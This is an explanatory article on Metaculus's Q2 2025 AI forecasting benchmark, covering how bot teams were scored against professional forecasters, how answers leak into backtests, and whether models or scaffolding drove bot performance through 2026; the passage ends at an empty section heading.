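# Metaculus's Q2 2025 AI forecasting benchmark: bots against professional forecasters

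## How the tournament was run and scored

Metaculus is an online platform where users put probabilities on future events and earn scores once the outcomes are known. By its count, they have made more than 3.2 million predictions on about 22,000 questions in twelve years. Since July 2024 it has also run tournaments for bots, which are programs that use one or more large language models to research a question and submit a forecast without human help. The fourth tournament covered April to June 2025 (Q2). *Q2 AI Benchmark Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) compared ten of the tournament's best bots with ten Pro Forecasters (Pros), whom Metaculus pays to forecast because they have strong track records and explain their reasoning clearly. The Pros won by a wide margin. Metaculus posted the write-up on 26 October 2025. The series has continued, and since February 2026 it has been called FutureEval.

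Metaculus planned the series as four quarterly contests with $30,000 in prizes each. It considered forecasting a good test of AI because good forecasts take complex reasoning and because nobody can train a model on answers that do not exist yet. Before the first contest, Metaculus thought AI was well below human level but catching up, and it wanted to find out how fast. Within months, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced a bot that it called superhuman, and critics publicly attacked its method. Metaculus sided with the critics and, while its first tournament was still running, published the statistical procedure it planned to follow.

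### Live questions and the leakage problem

The safe way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have not happened yet, wait for the outcomes, and score the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this the gold standard in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, but the wait can last months or years, so researchers usually use backtesting instead. They take a question whose outcome is already known, give the model only information from before some past date, and score its forecast immediately.

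Web search is one way the answer can still reach the model. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. A language model then graded the pages for information from after that date. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. In one case, a 2016 article on North Korean missiles included a list of related stories that mentioned a launch in December 2023.

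El Lahib and colleagues also measured the effect of leaks on 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, each of which had a page with a strong or direct leak. They used the Brier score, a squared-error measure on which lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% earns 0.25. Their model scored 0.24 with clean pages and about 0.11 with leaking ones. That drop is large enough to make a forecaster who barely beats a constant 50% forecast look very good, though it overstates the inflation across a whole benchmark because all 93 questions had a leak.

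Other leaks do not involve search. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, note that each new model trains on more recent data, so events that an older model had to forecast may already be in its successor's training data. Some researchers tell the model to ignore what it has learned, but *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that this is no substitute for real ignorance. The choice of question can also leak the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model that can detect that it is being graded in 2025 can rule out "yes" without forecasting.

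A bot can't use any of these routes on a question about the future, because the outcome isn't yet on any web page or in any training set. But testing this way is slower, since Metaculus gets only one set of results per tournament, on a few hundred questions, whereas a backtest can cover thousands in an afternoon.

With live questions, the one shortcut left to bots is copying human forecasts. Metaculus kept the Pros' forecasts private throughout and, from the start of the series, favoured questions that did not appear elsewhere. Bots could still look up related questions. Of the 19 prize-winning bot-makers who answered a survey after Q2, seven said their bots checked for forecasts on similar Metaculus questions or on prediction markets.

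### The bots, the Pros and their questions

Ninety-six bots entered, 54 from outside bot-makers and 42 run by Metaculus. The Metaculus bots, called Metac Bots, shared one simple prompt and differed mainly in their language model, so they also served as a comparison of models. Outside competitors could change their bots during the quarter, for instance to use a newer model, while the Metac Bots stayed the same.

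The bots faced 348 questions, not counting those that Metaculus annulled. Of these, 58% were binary (yes-or-no), 21% were numeric, asking for a quantity such as a count of measles cases, and 21% were multiple-choice. Topics included geopolitics, economics, elections, sport and technology. Of the binary questions, 80% resolved No, somewhat higher than the 70% in Metaculus's main question feed.

Metaculus released about 50 questions each week, one at a time, at any hour of the day or night. Each stayed open for two hours and closed before the next one opened. In the first tournament, bots had 24 hours per question. In the first quarter of 2025, according to Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, ten questions opened together at a random hour every weekday and closed an hour later. Bot owners have little chance to step in when the windows are this short and some fall in the middle of the night.

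The prize pool was $30,000. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a competitor's share is proportional to the square of its total score, so a competitor with twice another's score wins four times as much money. A competitor with a negative total wins nothing. Metaculus checked the winners' code and comments before paying out. Nineteen outside bot-makers won prizes, the largest of which was $7,550, according to Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament*.

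The ten Pros forecast in a separate tournament that the bots could not see. Each week Metaculus drew their questions at random from the bots' list, with some constraints to space out the schedule. The quarter before, it had picked them by hand to cover varied themes and avoid questions with correlated answers. The Pros received 100 questions. Metaculus annulled four and had problems matching three more to the bot versions, so the comparison between bots and humans uses the other 93.

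The Pros had two days for each question, and they could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. This suited Metaculus's aim of getting the best human benchmark it could, and it paid the Pros to make sure the questions got enough attention. The result therefore compares a group that could deliberate with bots that worked alone and had little time. Any Pro whose window closed after the bots' window could also use later news.

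Many competitors and Metac Bots used the same code to read multiple-choice answers. The code had a bug, so Metaculus relaunched the eight affected questions. Metac Bots also missed some questions because of provider outages or badly formatted responses.

### Choosing the teams and combining their forecasts

With so many bots and only 93 shared questions, a mediocre bot could easily have looked good against the Pros by luck. Metaculus compared this to tossing 100 fair coins five times each, where about three of them will land heads every time. To avoid this problem, it made a single comparison between one bot team and one Pro team.

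Metaculus chose the bot team using the 255 questions that only bots had answered, leaving out the other 93 of the 348, which were shared with the professionals. It added up each bot's spot peer scores (explained below) on those 255 and took the top ten. A bot could make the team through good luck on these questions, but that luck would not carry over to the 93 used for the comparison. Ranking the bots on the 93 instead would have favored those that had been lucky on them, making the bot team look stronger than it was.

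Ranking by the sum of scores favours bots that answered many questions over bots that got lucky on a few. It also kept two bots that joined late off the bot team, despite their high average scores. The team had seven outside bots and three Metac Bots. The Pro team included all ten Pros.

Metaculus gave some bot questions less weight than others because questions with linked outcomes provide less evidence of skill than independent ones. If a disease spreads, for example, the answers to fifteen questions about fifteen countries will tend to move together. In 2024 Metaculus proposed giving each question in a group of N logically related questions a weight of log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1). Each question in a group of three would then get a weight of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. In Q2 the weights ranged from 0 to 1, and all the questions shared with the Pros had a weight of 1.

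In 2024, Metaculus planned to choose the bot team by shortlisting ten bots and then keeping whichever group of them produced the most accurate median on the bot-only questions. In the fourth quarter, this left a "team" of one bot, according to Metaculus' *Q4 AI Benchmarking*. Metaculus switched to using the top ten bots in early 2025, so the scores from the two years are for somewhat different kinds of team.

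The method of combining forecasts depended on the type of question:

- For binary questions, the team forecast was the median. With ten members that is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth forecasts in order.
- For multiple-choice questions, it was the normalized median: the median for each option, rescaled so that the options add up to 100%. Medians of 50%, 30% and 10% become roughly 56%, 33% and 11%.
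- For numeric questions, each forecaster submits a whole probability distribution, and the team forecast was the average of these curves.

One extreme forecast hardly changes the median of ten forecasts, but it has a tenth of the weight in an average of ten forecast curves. If a team member didn't forecast on a question, the team forecast used the other members' forecasts.

### From probabilities to scores

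Every score here is based on the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A certain and correct forecast scores 0, and all others score below 0. The log score is "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. Metaculus illustrates this with a die. If the score were just the probability given to the right answer, someone who knows that a six has a 17% chance would average 0.72 by forecasting 17% and 0.80 by forecasting 5%, so they would do better by exaggerating. Under the log score, they do best by forecasting 17%. Metaculus also prefers the log score to the Brier score because it is more sensitive below 10% and above 90%, where many consequential events lie.

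The peer score measures a forecaster against everyone else on the same question. An older copy of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* has the formula:

peer score = 100 × (ln p − ln g)

Here p is the forecaster's probability for the actual outcome and g is the geometric mean of the other participants' probabilities for it. The scores on any question add up to zero, so a positive score is better than average. An ordinary peer score averages over the whole time a question is open, but the spot peer score uses only the forecast standing at one moment, which in both Q2 tournaments was when the question closed.

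With only two participants, g is just the opponent's probability. This gives the head-to-head score, the measure behind the main result. For a binary question that resolves Yes:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Say the bot team gives an event 60% and the Pro team gives it 75%. If it happens, the bot team scores 100 × ln(0.60 / 0.75), or about −22. If it does not happen, the formula uses the probabilities of No, 40% and 25%, and the bot team scores about +47. Two more cases show how uneven the stakes can be:

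| Bot team's probability of Yes | Pro team's probability of Yes | Bot team's score if Yes | Bot team's score if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | −22 | +47 |
| 10% | 3% | +120 | −7 |
| 1% | 10% | −230 | +10 |

A single question is therefore weak evidence of skill. If the true chance in the first row is 75%, the bot team loses about 5 points on average by forecasting 60%, but it gains 47 points a quarter of the time. When most questions resolve No, as they did in Q2, a few surprises can also outweigh many small differences. Metaculus limits their effect by keeping binary forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, which caps the score at 691 points in either direction.

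Multiple-choice questions use the same formula, applied to the probability each team gave the correct option. Numeric questions need an adjustment because each forecast is a curve. The score depends only on the curve's height at the true value, so a forecaster gets no credit merely for having a peak nearby. Metaculus keeps the height between 0.01 and about 35, on a scale where a flat forecast across the question's range has height 1. The largest possible gap between two forecasters would then be 100 × ln(35 / 0.01), or about 816 points, but Metaculus publishes a limit of 408 for numeric peer scores, so these scores are half what the plain formula would give. The older FAQ describes the same halving for a related score, to bring numeric and binary averages roughly into line.

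Metaculus defines the head-to-head score as a spot peer score between two participants, so the halving of numeric scores should also apply to the Q2 comparison. The bot team loses 69 points if it gives the correct answer to a binary question half the probability the Pros gave it, and 35 points if it gives the correct value on a numeric question half the Pros' probability density.

Metaculus's system rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability between a question's upper and lower bounds, so the very worst numeric forecasts were never scored. Some Metac Bots had forecasts rejected because their prompt did not mention the bounds. The website stops human forecasters from making the same mistake, but the rule still kept the bots from getting some very low scores.

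## The Pros' lead in Q2 2025

Over the 93 shared questions, the bot team's average head-to-head score against the Pro team was −20.03. Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval of −28.63 to −11.41 and a one-sided p-value of 0.00001.

For a binary or multiple-choice question, a score of −20 means the bot team gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability the Pro team gave it, because 100 × ln(0.82) is about −20. If the Pros gave an event a 50% chance and it happened, a bot team with that score gave it a 41% chance.

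In its write-up on late 2024, Metaculus used coin tosses to illustrate a smaller gap of about 9 points. One forecaster always gives the correct probability, 50%, while the other says 30% or 70% at random. To fall 20 points behind, the second forecaster would have to say 21% or 79% at random.

### How certain the lead was

The standard error measures how much the average would vary from one set of 93 questions to another. The 95% interval extends 8.61 points on each side of the average, which is about 1.99 standard errors for 93 questions, so one standard error is about 4.34 points. The average of −20.03 is therefore about 4.6 standard errors below zero, a t value of about −4.6.

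The p-value means that if the two teams were equally accurate in the long run, the Pros would get a lead this large in only about one in 100,000 sets of questions. It is not the probability that the bots were as good as the Pros. It also doesn't measure how far behind the bots were, because a lead of about 6 points would have had a similar p-value with ten times as many questions and the same spread of scores.

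The size of the lead is much less certain than its existence. The probability the bots gave the outcome was 89% of the Pros' at one end of the interval and 75% at the other. When Metaculus published its late-2024 results, in which the Pros' lead was not statistically significant, readers had asked for more emphasis on the size of the difference, as distinct from its significance. One pointed out that a contest with a single question could also have produced a non-significant result, and Metaculus accepted the point.

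The standard error of 4.34 over 93 questions implies that scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 42 points, twice the lead. According to Metaculus, the scores were roughly symmetric, with a slight lean towards bot losses and more extreme values on both sides than a normal distribution would have.

Some of the bots' wins in such contests are luck. In late 2024, Metaculus asked whether Nvidia would end the year as the world's most valuable company. The Pros knew it was worth about $3.6 trillion and gave it a 72% chance. The leading bot gave it a 3% chance, based on a value of $1.2 trillion. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot gained 124 points despite being far off on the company's value.

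The t-test also assumes that the 93 questions are independent. Some may have had linked outcomes, which would make the true uncertainty larger than the interval shows. This is unlikely to overturn the result. Even if the questions carried only as much information as 46 independent ones, the t value would be about −3.3 and the p-value about 0.001.

### Results by question type

The bot team lost to the Pros on all three types of question. The last column of this table converts Metaculus's published scores into the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome, as a share of the probability the Pros gave to it.

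| Question type | Questions | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability as a share of the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 55 | −14.8 | 86% |
| Numeric | 21 | −23.2 | 63% (probability density) |
| Multiple-choice | 17 | −32.9 | 72% |

The bots scored worst on the 17 multiple-choice questions, which account for about 30% of their total deficit. The numeric figure assumes that Metaculus halves numeric scores here, as it does in ordinary peer scores. If it does, the bots were proportionally furthest behind on numeric questions, though the halved scores don't show it.

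Metaculus warns readers to treat these comparisons cautiously because the samples are small. It gives no confidence interval for numeric questions because there were few of them and their scores failed a normality test. By a rough calculation, the 18-point difference between binary and multiple-choice questions is only about 1.6 standard errors, assuming scores on every type had the overall standard deviation of 42 points. But multiple-choice questions were also the bots' worst type in the previous quarter, which makes a real weakness there more likely.

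Part of the deficit may come from software errors. One prize-winning bot-maker told Metaculus that about 30% of the bot's individual runs failed on numeric and multiple-choice questions, usually because the model's output broke the format rules. Another said their biggest loss came from mishandling millions as a unit on a numeric question. Pros are less exposed to such failures because they type their forecasts into a website. But the bots still lost by almost 15 points on binary questions, where a forecast is a single number.

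### Individual Pros against individual bots

Metaculus also simulated a tournament in which every Pro and every bot competed individually on the 93 questions. The ten Pros took the first ten places. The Metac Bot that used OpenAI's o3 model, metac-o3, came 11th.

This rules out one possible explanation of the main result, that the Pros were ahead only because their forecasts combined better than the bots' did. But Metaculus has cautioned against relying on individual rankings because one of many bots may do well by luck, which is also why it compares teams. That concern would matter most if a bot had come near the top. Here, the number of bots makes the Pros' result more impressive, since any of the 96 could have been lucky and none beat even the lowest-ranked Pro.

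A bigger weakness of the individual ranking is that the Pros shared their forecasts and comments, so each Pro's score reflected some of the group's knowledge. The ten Pros who ranked above every bot therefore don't count as ten independent results. The ranking also used total scores, which lowers the rank of bots that missed questions. The team comparison avoids both problems by treating the Pros as one competitor and averaging over the questions the two teams had in common.

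### Was the match fair?

The Pros had two days for each question and the bots had two hours, but a short deadline is less of a handicap for a program than for a person. A Metac Bot makes one internet search, runs its prompt five times and submits the combined answer. The prize-winning bot-makers gave Metaculus advice for other competitors about missing information, weak models and bugs, and none mentioned the two-hour limit.

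The order of the two forecasting windows matters more than their length because it determines who had later news. In the spring 2026 tournament, the bots forecast during the last hour and a half of the Pros' window, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. A bot could therefore search for news up to the deadline, while a Pro who answered early and never returned relied on older information. The Q2 2025 write-up does not give the order. If the bots went first, the Pros could have had up to two more days of news, a substantial advantage on questions that resolve within weeks. That advantage, rather than better judgement, would account for some of the Pros' 20-point lead.

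Discussion gave the Pros an advantage, which Metaculus did not try to remove. Pros who spoke to Metaculus said that learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's forecasting habits had helped them. The bots benefited only from having their forecasts combined. The match was still more even than in some other benchmarks, because Metaculus set ten bots against ten people. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, an update on its ForecastBench project, objected that it compared one model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Metaculus's result applies to experts who talk to each other, and Pros working in isolation might have had a smaller lead.

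The Pros could also use AI tools. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses and outside research, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasts 24–28% more accurate. Experienced Pros might gain less than that, and those Metaculus asked said teamwork had helped them more than AI had. Nobody measured how well the Pros would have done without the tools, so the 20-point lead is that of experts with AI assistance over bots working without people. That is probably the useful comparison for someone deciding whether to replace a forecasting team with a bot, but it is less useful for measuring the gap between human and machine reasoning.

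Metaculus's system rejected the very worst numeric forecasts, which favoured the bots because these forecasts dropped out of the bot team's average instead of lowering it. Correcting for this would widen the Pros' lead, but probably only slightly. Metaculus saw the problem mainly in Metac Bots with weaker models, and the three on the bot team used o3 and o4-mini, which were among the stronger ones.

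The bot team might have been stronger if competitors had had more money to spend on models. The best model Metaculus tested in Q2 was o3, but few competitors asked for it when Metaculus offered them credits to pay for models, apparently because it was expensive. Still, two of the team's ten members were Metac Bots running o3, and the tournament's winning bot used o3 for one of its five final forecasts. Among the prize-winners who answered the survey, o3 was the most common model for final forecasts. Wider access to o3 would mainly have helped makers who could build a better bot with it than Metaculus did with its simple prompt.

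All the questions also had short horizons, because a live quarterly tournament can only score questions that resolve within the quarter. Both teams faced the same questions, so the comparison was still fair. But the Pros' lead on events a few weeks away does not show that they would also lead on events five years away, where fresh news matters less and there may be no close precedent.

### A different comparison with the same experts

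*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) also concluded that language models were well behind Metaculus's experts, but the evidence is much weaker than the headline numbers suggest. After the outcomes were known, Lu gave twelve models 464 binary questions that Metaculus had asked in the second half of 2024. The models received summaries of news articles from before each question closed and made five forecasts per question. The human forecasts came from the ten experts Metaculus had hired at the time.

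Lu scored everyone with the Brier score, on which lower is better. The best model, o3, scored 0.1352 and the experts 0.0225, but these figures are not directly comparable because o3's is an average over questions and the experts' is the median question's score. The two measures can differ greatly for the same forecaster. Suppose someone gives a 15% chance to each of 100 events, and 15 of them happen. The 85 that do not happen score 0.0225 each and the 15 that do score 0.7225 each. The median is 0.0225 and the average is 0.1275, even though the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

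Lu also reports the experts' averages, which allow a fairer comparison:

| Question set | Experts' average | Best model's average |
|---|---|---|
| Main set | 0.1573 (157 questions) | 0.1352 (o3, 334 questions) |
| Hold-out set | 0.1222 (41 questions) | 0.1307 (o3-pro, 130 questions) |

The model is ahead on the main set and the experts are slightly ahead on the hold-out set. Neither difference is much larger than its standard error, so these averages do not show that either side was better.

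Later news may have leaked into the main set, because Lu collected its articles after the fact and relied on publication dates to filter them. For the hold-out set, Lu collected the articles on the day each question opened. The o3 model did about equally well on both sets, scoring 0.1375 on the hold-out set, so leaked answers probably did not help it much.

A larger problem is that the experts answered only some of the questions in each set, while Lu's averages for the models cover all of them. The hold-out questions came from the last quarter of 2024, when Metaculus deliberately gave the Pros questions that were a little harder and more uncertain than the rest, which would make the experts look worse than they were. In the Q2 2025 comparison, both teams answered the same questions, so hard questions could not disadvantage only one team. Lu's comparison would also avoid this problem if it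 scored the models only on the questions the experts answered.

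## What the best bots did, and what Metaculus learned from them

In Q2 2025 every bot finished behind every Pro, but some bots did much better than others. Luck explains part of the difference. The rest comes from the language model a bot uses and from its scaffolding, which is the prompts, search steps, tools and rules for combining answers built around the model. Metaculus concluded from the Q2 results that the model mattered more. Within a year it was telling bot-makers that good scaffolding mattered too.

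### Three of the top ten

Panshul42, which won with 5,899 points, wrote separate research reports on the "outside view" (how often similar things have happened) and the "inside view" (the details of this case). On a question about whether a strike will end by Friday, the outside view would cover how long such strikes usually last, and the inside view would cover the state of the talks. The bot's maker first relied on ready-made search services, then switched to a six- or seven-step process in which the bot ran Google searches and read the web pages it found. The bot then combined five forecasts: two from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 (later Sonnet 4), two from OpenAI's o4-mini and one from o3. According to Metaculus, the maker improved the bot mostly by reading its output, and sometimes compared its forecasts with those of Metaculus users on about 35 questions.

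The runner-up, metac-o3, scored 5,131 points with a much simpler design. It made one search on AskNews, a news service for AI programs, and then ran a prompt of about 30 lines five times. The prompt tells the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No, and one that leads to Yes. The prompt also tells it to put extra weight on the status quo.

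TomL2bot, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came eighth with 3,288 points. The Metac Bot with the same model came 18th with 1,535. TomL2bot's maker, a former Metaculus employee who had written the original prompts for the Metac Bots, put most of his effort into the final prompt. TomL2bot also combined several forecasts and kept its predictions between a set minimum and maximum.

Capping protects a bot from overconfidence. Suppose the cap is 95% and the model's forecast is 99%. If the event happens, the bot scores about 4 points lower with the cap, because 100 × ln(0.99 / 0.95) is about 4. If the event does not happen, it scores 161 points higher, because it gave the actual outcome 5% instead of 1%. The cap therefore raises the bot's average score on these forecasts if more than about one in 40 of them are wrong.

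### Comparing models under one prompt

The 42 Metac Bots shared a prompt, so Metaculus could compare models without differences in scaffolding affecting the results. A few bots used the same model with different search services. Metaculus rescored them as if nobody else had entered.

The bot with o3 did significantly better than the best bot with any other model. Metaculus doubts that much of this lead came from the shared prompt suiting o3 unusually well, since its other experiments suggest that prompts matter less for stronger models. It recommended the models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 for bot makers on a budget.

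Some models have a setting that makes them reason for longer before they answer. In Q2 this seemed to help OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, but o3 did worse with it. The evidence was clearer in spring 2026, when Metaculus ran eight models with and without extra reasoning, and the version with more reasoning did better in all eight cases. If the setting made no difference and the results were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 256, but they are not fully independent because the bots all answered the same questions.

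Metaculus could not determine which search service was best. In Q2, AskNews ranked first when paired with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but two versions of Perplexity beat it when paired with DeepSeek-R1, and most of the error bars overlapped. The spring 2026 results were no clearer, and the error bars for AskNews overlapped even with those of a bot that did no research. These comparisons can detect so little that the overlap does not mean search is unimportant. Metaculus's 2026 synthesis cites a live test of another system, AIA Forecaster, whose error score became 3.6 times as bad without search.

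### Models against scaffolding

Metaculus's main argument was that its simple bots kept doing well. In each of the first four tournaments, a Metac Bot with a recent model finished in the top six, and one won in the first quarter of 2025. Wilson and Bash had already concluded from that quarter's results that the model mattered most and that scaffolding brought only marginal gains.

The rankings are weaker evidence than they look, because o3 was too expensive for most competitors to use, as o1 had been the quarter before. The second-place finish of metac-o3 shows that a strong model with a simple prompt can beat weaker models with more elaborate scaffolding, but it doesn't show how much good scaffolding would improve o3's performance.

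A better test is to compare each outside bot with the Metac Bot that used the same model. Metaculus found that few outside bots beat their counterparts. Panshul42 scored 15% more than metac-o3, but the difference was within the margin of error. This comparison may also understate the benefit of Panshul42's scaffolding, because four of the bot's five forecasts came from models that did worse than o3 under the shared prompt.

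TomL2bot had the clearest advantage over its counterpart, averaging 9.5 points per question (95% interval 5.2 to 13.9) against 4.6 (−0.4 to 9.6). The difference is roughly 1.5 standard errors if the two errors are treated as independent. Metaculus singled out this pair because the difference was large, so luck probably accounts for some of it. But each average is uncertain by four or five points either way, so a useful improvement from scaffolding could easily go undetected.

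Metaculus said its results might also be explained by good prompts and structures being much rarer than bad ones, and bot-makers not having found them yet, but it leaned towards the view that models matter more. In later tournaments, simple bots with current models should have stayed near the top if models matter more, but fallen behind if makers were finding good prompts and structures.

The amateurs' success seemed to support Metaculus's view. After adjusting for missed questions, the top three outside bot makers were all students or hobbyists, and none had spent more than 80 hours on their bot. Three commercial entrants came next. *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting* argues that companies should dominate these tournaments if scaffolding gives a large advantage, since a team of engineers can build a complicated system more easily than one person working in their spare time.

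That argument works only if good scaffolding takes a lot of labour, but scaffolding may depend more on good ideas. Panshul42's maker built a fairly elaborate bot in 41 to 80 hours. Hobbyists can evidently do well even when simple bots do not. In spring 2026, they made seven of the top ten bots, all of which beat every Metac Bot.

### What the Q2 prize-winners reported

Metaculus compared how the 19 prize-winners in its survey had built their bots with how they scored. It divided each total score by the share of questions the bot had answered, so that late entrants were not penalized. After this adjustment, Panshul42 scored 6,256.

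| Practice | Average difference in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on custom questions | +2,216 | +912 to +3,519 |
| Combining several forecasts | +1,799 | +1,017 to +2,582 |
| Extensive manual review of output | +1,041 | −223 to +2,305 |

The result for custom questions is hard to interpret because Metaculus wanted to know who had written and resolved their own questions, but at least one bot maker probably ticked the box for testing on existing Metaculus questions. The interval for manual review includes zero.

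Combining forecasts should help because, under a log score, the average of several probabilities never scores worse than those probabilities do on average. Suppose two runs of a bot give an event 40% and 80%. Their average, 60%, scores about 6 points better than the two runs do on average if the event happens, and about 14 points better if it doesn't. The gain is small if the runs agree, and an average can still lose to the best single forecast. Weak members also lower a team's score. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of all 274 bots did about 12 points worse against the Pros than a team of the top ten.

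The survey cannot show how much of the 1,799 points came from combining forecasts. Makers who combined them may also have used better models, spent more money or fixed more bugs. The number of model calls per question correlated with score (0.40), but combining forecasts requires more calls, so the two findings may reflect the same thing. Because the survey included only winners, a practice that helped weak bots reach prize level but did little for strong ones could look useless.

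The correlation between development time and score was only 0.20. With 19 bots in the survey, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.3 to +0.6, so extra hours may have been fairly useful or useless.

### Scaffolding begins to matter

By the Fall 2025 tournament, most bot makers had followed the advice about models. Metaculus's survey was answered by 39 makers, including 29 prize-winners, and 34 of the 39 used a frontier model (one of the most capable available). Differences in scaffolding then became easier to see. The best Metac Bot with the standard setup came 14th of 134, and a modified version that searched in several steps came 10th.

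The top five bots with more elaborate scaffolding beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question when all of them ran GPT-5. Simple bots were gaining about 0.9 points a month from better models, so Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding was equivalent to about nine months of model progress. The range is about six to twelve months, and it applies to the most successful scaffolds, which probably also had some luck. But this is better evidence about scaffolding than the Q2 rankings, because the bots used the same model.

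Metaculus used an automated process to optimize a prompt for GPT-4.1, judging each version by how closely its forecasts matched those of Metaculus users. The optimized prompt scored lower than the ordinary one in the live Fall tournament, averaging 2.8 points per question compared with 4.7.

In spring 2026 the best Metac Bot came 18th of 173. Metaculus attributes this to improved scaffolding, and to newer models that make better use of it. That is probably right, but the best Metac Bot used GPT-5.1 all season, while nine of the ten highest-placed makers who answered the survey had used the newer GPT-5.4. The Metac Bots' lower rank therefore overstates the benefit of scaffolding alone.

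### What the spring 2026 survey could establish

Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* tested whether 33 features of bots and their makers correlated with average score in spring 2026. It used the 42 surveyed bots that had answered at least 100 questions. Using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast had the strongest correlation (0.42), followed by checking similar questions or prediction markets (0.34), reading web pages directly (0.33) and hours spent developing the bot (0.32).

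Each of these four had a p-value below 0.05. But with 33 tests, we would expect one or two to fall below 0.05 by chance even if none of the features mattered. Metaculus used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts. In simple cases, the correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides it by its rank, counting from the smallest. This raises GPT-5.4's p-value from 0.007 to about 0.24, and the other three to about 0.32. Accepting all four would mean tolerating false alarms in about a third of such findings. Metaculus had set its limit at 5%, so none of the 33 results counted as significant.

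The features may still be useful. A single feature would have needed a correlation of nearly 0.5 to pass, which is high for one choice among many. The sample also overrepresented prize winners, who made up 62% of the makers in the analysis but 28% of all participants.

Several practices that had looked promising in earlier surveys did not stand out again. The table gives their correlations with score:

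| Feature | Q2 2025 | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping forecasts | – | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Estimating historical rates explicitly | – | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 |
| Number of research sources | – | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Model calls per question | +0.40 | – | +0.20 |
| Development hours | +0.20 | +0.08 | +0.32 |

In spring, combining forecasts had a correlation of −0.19 with scores, and manual review had a correlation of zero. The figure for combining forecasts is hard to interpret if nearly every bot does it, because the comparison then depends on the few that don't. In the fall, 86% of the winners combined forecasts. The surveys also covered different groups and measured scores differently, so some of the changes between them may have nothing to do with the practices.

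The evidence for checking similar questions and markets was stronger. In the Fall survey, 34% of winners looked up similar questions that had already resolved, and no non-winner did. But when a bot looks up live forecasts or market prices, its score partly reflects the judgement of those forecasters and traders. TomL2bot's maker tried looking up Metaculus forecasts in Q2 and found it did not help.

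### What bot-makers found when they added complexity

*Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 people who built prize-winning bots for the fall 2025 and spring 2026 tournaments. Many had added complicated reasoning steps that did not help. One bot combined 54 predictions, built from low, middle and high scenarios that it then split again. Another weighted eight predictions by the model's confidence in each. Both were among the less successful bots in the study. One maker of a top-five bot said that "complexity is unintuitively bad" and that elaborate additions usually did worse than leaving the model alone.

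The same maker had nevertheless put a lot of work into research. On a question about a website's list of "Freedom Cities", the bot analysed an image of the page and counted 29 dots. It then found that the page dated from 2022 and that its author had since changed jobs. This made an update unlikely, so the bot gave 29 cities a 90% chance. Other makers struggled to give their bots access to data that a person could easily find, such as figures in interactive dashboards or the price of plywood at Home Depot.

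This suggests that scaffolding helps most when it gives the model information it would otherwise lack. The spring survey weakly supports this. Makers who focused on research tended to score higher than those who focused on reasoning, though that correlation was not significant either. Dhawka and colleagues interviewed only winners, so they could not check whether unsuccessful makers had done just as much research.

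The makers often could not tell which changes had helped. Only two described testing their bots on past questions, and later news can leak into such tests. One said this cost about $1 per question and called the results "really noisy" even with 100 questions. By a rough calculation from the spread of Q2 scores, a bot's average over 100 questions is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Running the old and new versions on the same questions removes some of that noise, but an improvement of a point or two would still be hard to detect.

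## Whether the gap was closing, 2024 to 2026

Metaculus has published six comparisons between a bot team and a Pro team. The Pros scored higher in all six. Their lead grew in early 2025 but had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

| Tournament | Shared questions | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 113 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | 122 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
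| Q1 2025 | 96 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | – | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer interval is an estimate, worked back from the two-sided p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports.

Metaculus also ran a bot tournament in fall 2025 but does not appear to have published a comparison with Pros for that season. Its list of benchmark posts up to May 2026 includes a survey of the fall bot-makers and a collection of their advice, but no Pro results. The spring 2026 write-up also measures the bots' progress from Q2 2025. The data therefore cannot show when between mid-2025 and early 2026 the bots caught up, or whether they caught up gradually.

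### The first four tournaments

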